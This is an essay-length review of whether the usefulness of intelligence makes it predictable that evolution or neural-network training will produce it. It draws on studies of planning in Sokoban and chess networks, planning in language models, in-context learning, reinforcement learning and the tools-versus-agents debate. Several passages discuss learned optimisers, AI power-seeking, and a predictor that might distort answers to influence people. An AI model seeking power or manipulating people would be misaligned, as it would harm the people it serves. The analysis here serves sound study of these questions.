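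A similar result for prediction is easy to check. There are 32 five-digit sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose a program is given the first four digits and has to predict the fifth. After 0101 it might continue the pattern and predict 0, but the 32 sequences include both 01010 and 01011. Every other beginning also has one sequence ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so the program will be right for exactly 16 of the 32 sequences, whether it predicts that patterns will continue, predicts that they will break, or follows any other rule.

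The theorem gives every sequence equal weight, and nearly all long sequences have no pattern to learn. There are about 10³⁰ sequences of 100 binary digits. Fewer than 2⁵⁰ computer programs are shorter than 50 binary digits, so programs that short can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of these sequences. Even a method that is excellent at finding simple patterns therefore gains almost nothing on average across all sequences.

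Real environments are much more regular than that, so a method that predicts patterns will continue will beat one that predicts they will break. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence avoids the theorem in a similar way, by giving more weight to simple environments.

But the theorem doesn't show whether many real tasks share enough structure for one general method to beat a collection of narrow ones, so we have to study the tasks to find out.

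### From what success requires to what a process produces

None of these theorems shows that an optimisation process will produce a successful agent. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well on long goals must contain a world model. To predict that evolution or training will produce a world model, we also need a reason to expect it to produce such an agent. Similarly, biologists could have known from the start what Lenski's bacteria needed to feed on citrate without knowing that only one of the twelve populations would evolve the ability.

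In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad identifies a similar gap in arguments that advanced AI systems will seek power. An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach many of its goals. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Natural selection isn't constrained by moral values, but it can also fail to produce something useful, because the path to it is blocked or the benefits are too small.

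Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain how abilities such as imagination and reasoning about intentions arose in nature. An animal that could die if it failed a task would have to get it right the first time. If it did this reliably for simple tasks with several steps, it would need a world model, which could then support many other abilities. They suggest that biologists might not need complex social lives or unpredictable food supplies to explain these abilities. But many animals face deadly tasks, and most have not evolved anything like human reasoning. Biologists would still have to explain why some lineages became good at long tasks while others survived without that skill, and social life or food supplies may be part of the answer.

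The theorem also makes general success seem harder to achieve. Richens and colleagues note that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If the world is too complicated or changeable to learn, no process can produce an agent that succeeds reliably at such tasks, however useful that agent would be.

The theorem requires a more accurate world model as goals get longer and failures get rarer. Because this requirement rises smoothly, an agent can start with a crude model and short goals. It could then develop a good model through small improvements, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Each improvement would also have to raise the agent's score, which depends on what the optimisation process rewards and whether the agent can already use the extra knowledge.

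## Do neural networks learn to plan and to learn because it helps them?

The theorems about what a successful agent must contain don't establish whether training will produce one. Researchers can check this directly in neural networks, because they can record every number inside a trained network, change some of them to see how its behaviour changes, and train the same network again on different data. The two abilities they have studied most closely are learned planning and in-context learning. Learned planning is a network's ability to compare possible future actions internally, which it acquires through training rather than programming. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

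### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every parameter, so it can improve a large network much faster than random variation could. In a network with 1.3 million parameters, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error by less than a thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the slope, and half the time it makes the error worse. The gap grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Natural selection partly makes up for this disadvantage by testing enormous numbers of variants at once.

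Gradient descent also loses fewer small improvements than evolution does. Most beneficial mutations soon disappear by chance, for example because the organism carrying one dies before it reproduces, and a slight improvement to a network doesn't face that risk. Improvements to different parts of a network can also build up together, whereas beneficial mutations in different bacteria competed with each other in Lenski's flasks.

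However, gradient descent, like natural selection, follows only the local slope, so a valley of worse performance can block it too. Each step usually estimates the slope from a small random sample of the training examples, and the resulting fluctuations may carry the network across a shallow valley, but this isn't guaranteed.

The other major difference is that people set the score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains that developers keep some examples out of training because a network could get a perfect score on the rest just by memorising them. These test examples can reveal memorisation but don't prevent it, since gradient descent never uses them. To make memorising a poor strategy, developers have to change the training data or the score.

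### When should training produce an optimiser?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers when a trained network would itself become an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A program that works through possible chess moves is an optimiser, but a bottle cap is not, although its designer optimised it to keep water in.

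They expected optimisers mainly where tasks are varied. Training can prepare a network's responses in advance, or it can build a search procedure that finds a response when the network needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model, in which training maximises

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total training effort, N is the number of different situations the network will face, x is the amount of searching the network itself does in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build a procedure that does that much searching. Training divides the remaining effort among all N situations, but the search procedure works in every one.

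Suppose each unit of search takes 50 units of training effort to build. If that effort went into prepared responses instead, each of the N situations would get 50/N units. With 10 situations, each gets 5 units, so preparing responses is better. With 1,000 situations, each gets 0.05, and search is 20 times as good. The model overstates the advantage of search because it assumes that every situation needs a completely different response. In many games, a few rules of thumb cover thousands of positions.

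Limited capacity could also favour search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze, so a process that favours compact solutions might produce a general maze-solver even if the training used only one maze. But a very small network has no room for a search procedure, and saving space matters less in a very large one.

Evolution may have been under more pressure than gradient descent to produce systems that work things out for themselves. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it doesn't need to compress them in this way.

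Finally, search has to help with the problem, as it does in chess and Go, where there are many branching possibilities, and the network needs time to search. Prepared responses are more useful to a network that must answer at once than to one that can store intermediate results and return to them. Even when both conditions hold, training may not find a search procedure, because much of the procedure might have to be in place before it improved the score at all.

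Hubinger and colleagues presented these conditions as hypotheses and expected optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Some of the best evidence has since come from a very small network that plays a puzzle game.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed a network for such games that has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Like the hide-and-seek agents, it learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. Nobody programs it to plan or gives it a model of the game.

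In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They trained simple detectors, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way a box would next be pushed off each square. The predictions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

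A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long one. When they altered the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases respectively. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage as the plans became readable.

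*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network with about 1.3 million parameters. The researchers could predict its box moves 50 steps ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. Six extra thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. It seems to have done this to gain time, because its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. About three-quarters of the early circles also disappeared when the researchers gave the network six thinking steps first.

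Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Certain parts of its memory each represent movement in one direction. Activity in these parts extends a route by spreading from square to square. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Wiping the stored contents of these parts cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other parts. The team found the same kind of mechanism in four more networks it had trained independently.

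That repetition is unusually good evidence of predictability, because someone who had studied the first network could have predicted what the other four would contain. The networks probably learned to plan because the levels were so varied. Training used about 900,000 levels, too many for a small network to memorise, and a simple rule such as "push the nearest box towards the nearest target" often makes a level unsolvable. Planning could probably also improve in small steps, because a plan that reaches one square further should help with slightly harder levels.

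But the designers had made planning easier to learn. The network's memory has a cell for each square of the grid, and the network runs several times per move, so it can store a route and extend it before acting. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a more ordinary type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

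It is less clear that the network is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. In 2024, Taufeeque's team found no sign that the network keeps several complete plans at once, gives each a value and picks the best, though the team had low confidence in this negative result. The network may instead repair a single plan until it works, which is still planning.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate, hand-written search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and still plays very well on its own. The paper starts with 900,000 chess puzzles. To find positions that call for looking ahead, it discards those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong,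 which leaves about 22,500.

In these puzzles, a probe of the network's activity could predict the player's best move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers then disturbed that activity one square at a time. Disturbing the square where that future move would end typically did as much damage as cutting the probability of the correct immediate move from 50 to 13 per cent. Disturbing most other squares did far less damage. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the future move's square to the immediate move's square.

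Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

The chess result is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result that planning arises simply because it is useful. During training, a hand-written search examined many lines of play, and the network learned to predict which moves the search would examine most. The network's score therefore measured how well it reproduced the results of the search's planning. A network with too little time to carry out the whole search can still match those results more closely by looking a few moves ahead.

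Leela's look-ahead also doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move each layer of the network would have chosen. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these had a forced checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves, and most of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this bias, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

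Preferring safe moves takes less computation than calculating ahead, and it is right in most positions. The training score did reward the correct move in these puzzles, but such puzzles were probably too rare to outweigh the benefit of caution in other positions. So a network can have a useful ability and still follow a simpler habit.

### Do language models plan their sentences?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token, but the next token may depend on what comes later. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" rather than "a" if it is going to write "accountant".

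Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences like this to test Qwen-3 models. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word makes it produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. The researchers found activity in this model that represented "accountant" before the model had written the article. Suppressing this activity made the model worse at choosing "an". Boosting it helped models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these seem to have an early form of the same mechanism.

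"A" is much more common than "an", so always writing "a" is simpler than planning and right most of the time. Planning for the exceptions reduces error only a little further, which may be why only larger models do it reliably. Where the right answer was "a", neither suppressing nor boosting the planning activity made much difference.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before starting the second line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, and the model then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers inserted a different planned word at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the new line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers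 found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Jacopin tried a similar experiment on four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he inserted a word at the line break, the model usually began the new line with that word and kept the same rhyme. He also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that a Gemma model seemed to improvise its rhyme, whereas Claude had planned one. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger models they tested rhymed more than half the time but seldom planned far ahead.

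*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disagree partly about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about a future word that a probe can detect from information that affects what the model writes. The methods also have limits. Jacopin's search could find only activity that directly promotes a rhyming word, so it might have missed a plan stored in another form.

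A model can probably produce many rhymes by improvising, because most common English words have several rhymes and it can often find one that fits when it reaches the end of the line. Improvising usually only makes the line weaker, whereas in Sokoban it may make the puzzle unsolvable.

### A proof that training can find a search method

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to search. The task is to find a route through a set of points joined by one-way links. Depth-first search does this by following links until it reaches a dead end, then going back to the last point with an untried link. After training on examples with a single pattern of links, the transformer can carry out depth-first search on any other pattern with the same number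 of points.

The proof shows that a series of small improvements can lead to a search method, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues had left open. But Ma and Sojoudi made the learning considerably easier. They fixed the first of the network's two layers in advance and trained only part of the second. Each carefully chosen training example demonstrated the search step by step, including when to turn back. They also chose the starting values, which matter because the part of the network that handles turning back may never begin to work if all the trainable values start out equal.

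They separately showed that a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead at each move, if k is at least 3. Five layers are enough for 5 steps, and ten layers for 129. However, the proof about training covers only two layers, and it shows that a network can learn from demonstrations of search, which is easier than discovering search from a reward for reaching the goal.

### In-context learning

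In-context learning is a better test of whether usefulness predicts what training produces, because a network often has two ways to do the same job. A model that has to name the animal in a picture can store the names of animals in its parameters, or it can find a similar picture earlier in its input and copy the label. Only the second method works for an animal that was not in the training data. Researchers can change the data to make either method more useful, then see which one the model learns.

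Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of labelled images. In-context learning emerged when the data were bursty (the same items appeared in clusters) and contained many rare classes of item. Ordinary language has both properties. For example, a surname may appear ten times in one news story and then not again for a million words. In-context learning was also stronger when the meaning of an item changed from one sequence to another.

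This closely matches Stephens's rule about when animals should learn instead of relying on instinct. A label that never changes is worth storing in the parameters. If it changes between sequences but stays the same within one, the network has to learn it again for each sequence.

The right data were not enough on their own. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, did not acquire in-context learning from the same kind of data that produced it in transformers. The ability would have been just as useful to recurrent networks, so the training environment cannot explain the difference. Their structure presumably made the ability harder to learn by gradient descent.

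Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar dependence on variety in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task had a hidden linear rule for calculating one number from several others, and the network had to infer the rule from examples. Networks trained on few rules learned to work out which of those rules was in use, so they did badly with new ones. Above a certain number of training rules, networks could handle new rules too. The best strategy for the training data was still to consider only the rules in it, but there were now so many that a general method was easier to learn, much as Hubinger's argument about limited capacity would suggest.

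An ability can also appear and then fade. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers for much longer on a task like Chan's. In-context learning emerged, lasted for a while and then declined, while the training error continued to fall. The networks could also solve the training task without in-context learning, so training gradually replaced one working solution with another. Some of the Avida populations similarly lost the ability to relearn signals.

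In 2025, Singh and a largely overlapping team found that the replacement for in-context learning was a hybrid, in which the network relies on labels stored in its parameters but uses the examples in its input to narrow down the choice. The two methods compete, yet they share some internal parts. In-context learning could emerge quickly only because the slower hybrid was developing at the same time and supplied parts that in-context learning needed.

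Someone who knew only that in-context learning was useful for this task could have predicted that the network would have the ability halfway through training, but not that it would lose it by the end. The ability faded because another method scored slightly better in training, even though it was worse at handling anything new. Large language models have kept the ability, probably because their training text is too varied for them to store an answer to everything.

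### When narrow rules are enough

Networks can also get excellent scores with a collection of narrow rules. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the answer is near 92. Another part has memorised that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. If asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

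A neural network can use a narrow rule in very different tasks. The part of Claude that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts times in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it works out the year of a journal volume from its number. So a general skill may partly consist of many small ones that the network can combine.

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict accurately also discovers the underlying law. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict very well where a planet would go next. According to Newton, the pull between a planet and its star depends on their masses and on the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should easily learn to predict the force on a planet. But when the researchers trained the network a little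 further to predict forces, its predictions implied a strange formula for gravity that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

Before Newton, people could predict planetary positions from the shapes of orbits. The network was scored only on predicting positions, a narrow skill that doesn't require Newton's law, so training favoured representing forces only if this made the positions easier to predict. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it concerns agents pursuing goals that take many steps, and the network only predicted its observations and never had to act to achieve anything.

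Vafa's experiment shows that even near-perfect performance on one task is weak evidence that a network has learned something more general. It doesn't show that networks can't learn general laws. If the training had included falling apples, tides and spacecraft as well as planets, a single law might have been simpler than a separate rule for each.

### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning?

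Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems many times and receives a reward for each success.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pretrained model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The model had started to correct its own mistakes, although the reward depended mainly on the final answer. Bush and colleagues compare this with how their Sokoban agent revised its plans.

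But the pretrained model may already have been able to reason in this way. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. The result is not conclusive, because a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach a correct number through bad reasoning.

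Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion the same year. They continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. The resulting model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. It tended to improve most where the original had been weakest.

A third experiment helps explain why results differ. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues gave two models of the same size, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, identical reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen improved far more. Even before this training, it sometimes checked its work and backtracked from dead ends, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers showed Llama examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

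Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces. Suppose training gives a model 16 attempts at a problem. If it succeeds one time in 20, there is a 56 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds one time in a million, that chance is about one in 60,000, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing from the problem. The same problem would arise in giving Clune's bacteria an IQ test. A wide range of problems helps because a model can learn from the easier ones and then begin to succeed at harder ones.

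In this case, then, the outcome depended more on whether a path of small improvements existed than on how useful reasoning was. Reasoning would have been equally useful to Llama and Qwen, but only Qwen already showed some of it. Reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills, so it does more than select from a fixed list of solutions, but the skills themselves come largely from pretraining on text in which people explain, check and correct their thinking. The Sokoban network is better evidence that reward alone can produce planning, because it started from random parameters and was trained without examples of plans. However, it learned to plan for only one kind of puzzle.

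## What changes when developers want intelligent systems?

The people who train neural networks can aim at a goal, which natural selection cannot do. A company can decide to build an intelligent system before anyone knows how, and pay for years of work that brings in no money. The expectation that intelligence will be useful can be enough to start that work, whereas in evolution a trait's usefulness makes no difference until some organism has the trait.

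### Developers as optimisers

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) compares evolved and engineered intelligence. Evolution produces separate organisms that must keep themselves alive, so each needs general life skills. Engineers can assemble a system from components, judge it by how well it does one job, and copy it by downloading a file. Differences like these affect all five conditions that must hold for usefulness to make intelligence predictable.

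| Condition | Natural selection | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| A path of improvements | Each step must help now, or spread by luck | Can pay for steps that don't help yet |
| Benefits greater than costs | Measured in offspring | Measured in money, prestige or curiosity, including expected future gains |
| No cheaper substitute | Keeps a substitute that works | Can change the score to rule out a substitute |
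| Enough variation and time | Random mutations over many generations | Fewer attempts, but deliberate ones |
| Surroundings that reward generality | Depends on where the species lives | Can choose varied training tasks |

Natural selection can't favour a change because of benefits it might lead to later, but a company can pay for research on that basis, so fitness valleys are less of an obstacle to it. Suppose a company thinks that a new method would cost $1 billion to develop, has a 1 in 20 chance of working and would be worth $100 billion if it worked. The expected return is $5 billion, so the investment makes sense even though the company will probably lose its money.

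Neural networks crossed such a valley. In 2004, when most AI researchers preferred other methods, a Canadian research institute began funding a small group around Geoffrey Hinton, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, to keep working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. LeCun is now looking for another new method. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), investors gave his company $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. The company promises to invent technology that can cope with the real world better than products like ChatGPT.

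Successful designs also spread faster among developers than in evolution, where distantly related species such as crows and whales cannot copy each other's brains. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and within a few years nearly every large language model was based on it. Drexler adds that engineered systems can pool their experience. If 10,000 cars each record a day of driving, the next version of their software can learn from all 10,000 days.

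But developers choose only the network, the data and the score. Gradient descent sets the parameters, and it still follows whatever improves the score immediately. Developers can sometimes help when it gets stuck, as researchers did when they showed the Llama model how to check its work, but they have to know which ability is missing.

### Three reasons to expect planners

Developers who want useful systems may not want every ability that makes up human intelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether developers would have reason to build systems that pursue objectives by making and carrying out plans, using a model of the world. He is most interested in planners whose models are broad enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, also plans, but its model covers only the board.

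Carlsmith's first reason is that planning is useful. Running a business or designing an experiment involves choosing actions for their likely effects, often in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. A system that couldn't do this would be much less valuable.

The second reason is that the available techniques may favour planners even for jobs that don't need planning. Many jobs provide too little data to train a separate system for each. The most efficient solution may be to train one planner that learns new tasks quickly, and then adapt it to each job.

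The third is that planning may be a by-product of sophistication. A network that learns to predict text extremely well might develop internal planning, whether or not its developers want or notice it. Several simple systems might also behave like a planner when they interact.

Only the first of these reasons depends on planning being useful to the people who build or buy the system. If customers would pay just as much for a system that couldn't plan, the first reason would disappear, but the other two would remain. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the only cheap wood burns easily. Carpenters will make flammable tables, although nobody wants a flammable one.

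Usefulness can still matter in the by-product argument, because planning may reduce a network's training error, as it probably did in Sokoban. Carlsmith notes that planning is more likely to arise as a by-product if it is a very useful kind of thinking. Usefulness in this sense depends on how planning affects the training score, regardless of what anyone wants.

Carlsmith gives the first reason the most weight, and says he would be considerably reassured if planning turned out not to be especially useful. But he is also wary of it. People have often assumed that a machine will need whatever ability humans use for a task, which is like assuming that squirrels bury nuts because they have thought about the winter. He thinks such claims have a poor record.

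### Could a collection of tools do the job?

In this debate, a tool is a system that provides information and leaves the action to people. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent could make the same calculation and then drive the car itself.

Drexler argued in 2019 that tools and narrow agents could do everything customers want. People pay for services, such as translation or spacecraft design, and no single service needs every ability. Developers could build a specialised system for each new demand and gradually automate the work of building them. The collection would be generally intelligent without any single system in it having to be.

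He concluded that a single, self-improving general agent would have "no compelling value". Yet he thought someone would probably build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. People can want intelligent machines for reasons other than practical usefulness.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) predicts that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is economic. People would rather be driven somewhere than get excellent driving directions, and having a person approve each step slows everything down. If a program takes ten minutes to prepare a trade and a person takes ten minutes to check it, making the program instantaneous would only double the speed of the whole process. Removing the person would then be the only way to make it much faster.

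Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers, gives some idea of how this can happen. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose between the computer's suggestions. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how to use their computation. He offers a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act whenever acting helps, and otherwise decline to act and work as a tool.

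The proof compares the best possible systems rather than the ones that training will find. An agent has to learn when to act, and Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complicated from scratch. He also uses "action" very broadly, to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input. All transformers have attention, but that doesn't make them agents in the usual sense.

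### What companies built instead

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were selling general models as agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, can edit files, run programs and correct their own errors without a person approving every step. Branwen's economic argument has therefore held up well. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that companies make AI more agentic because their users want it.

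His claim about intelligence has held up less well. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing the data or acting in the world. Reinforcement learning then helped make them better agents. Drexler reviewed his earlier report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023) and similarly observed that language models had shown that systems can learn a great deal "without striving and acting".

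Drexler also conceded that he had expected a specialised system for each service. Instead, a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still saw no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent is better than a team of task-focused ones. But he now thought general agents were easier to build than he had supposed, and that their development "seems likely".

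Specialised systems still lead in some fields. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about 40 years of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from its own neural network alongside those from its physics-based model. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its public database covers more than 200 million proteins.

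Fields such as weather forecasting and protein structure prediction suit narrow systems because they have many examples, a clear score and essentially the same problem every time. Much office work has none of these. A general agent can also use narrow systems instead of doing their work itself, for example by looking up a weather forecast or running AlphaFold to get the shape of a protein. The result is partly the collection of services that Drexler described, but a general model coordinates them.

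### A predictor with no goals

Bengio wants developers to stop combining intelligence with agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, for developing more advanced AI safely, or as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

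*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might produce such a system. For example, a flat-Earth web page would enter the training data as a record that somebody claimed the Earth is flat, not as a fact about the Earth. The system would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the data. Its training score would never depend on what happened after it answered.

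Because of this last rule, training would not reward a predictor for distorting its answers to influence people. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which should be rare if nothing in training encourages it.

Suppose that a disaster would happen only if the system underestimated 30 separate risks, and that each estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors were independent, the chance of underestimating all 30 would be about one in a billion. If something in the training pushed many estimates down together, the chance could be far higher, so the argument depends heavily on whether training has this effect.

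Carlsmith's by-product argument raises a further doubt, because even a system that only makes predictions may do better by planning which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow. Bengio and colleagues want to put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect. They accept that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it the results.

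Nobody had finished building a Scientist AI by July 2026, when LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop it, announced that Nvidia had donated computing for the work. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail to attach to other companies' models. This is a more modest aim than replacing agents.

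### How strong is the demand?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. That is roughly $30 million every 40 minutes, and they planned to spend considerably more in 2026. LawZero started with $30 million in total, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

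These figures measure the demand for general intelligence only loosely. They include some investment that has nothing to do with AI, and a data centre can run either a general agent or a program that selects advertisements. But they show that companies will spend enormous sums on AI before they know how much they will earn from it.

The possible reward helps explain this. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. If so, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be worth $10 billion. The estimate is very rough, and no company could keep the whole sum, but investors don't need good odds when the possible reward is so large.

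Developers' own wishes may matter less than this suggests, because competition between companies is also an optimisation process. Suppose nine companies out of ten would rather sell tools, but customers prefer the tenth company's agents. The tenth will grow, and the others will have to copy it or lose business. The industry can then move towards agents even if most people in it would have chosen otherwise. Bengio and colleagues argue that commercial and military competition is already selecting for more agentic systems in this way.

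### From a working model to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that AI may transform society, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. In slides about the essay, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test results don't show whether a product is useful.

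Prospect magazine describes two of their examples. Programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed when hospitals used them. One widely used program missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at a hospital in Michigan. Self-driving cars have taken much longer to develop than people expected, because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Google began its project in 2009, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities but are still unavailable to most people.

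This is good evidence that strong demand doesn't guarantee rapid adoption, but weaker evidence about whether developers will produce general intelligence, since a company could build a very intelligent system long before most hospitals used it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the essay has significant flaws and that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, may bring enormous changes.

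The essay's thesis is also hard to test against any particular model. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that people who came to share their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute their view.

### What slows developers down

Narrow systems are cheaper to run, so developers have a reason to use them wherever they are good enough. Suppose a bank checks 10 million card payments a day for fraud. A general model that costs one cent per check would cost the bank $100,000 a day, while a small specialised program that costs a thousandth as much would do the job for $100. The general model would have to catch enough extra fraud to cover the $99,900 difference.

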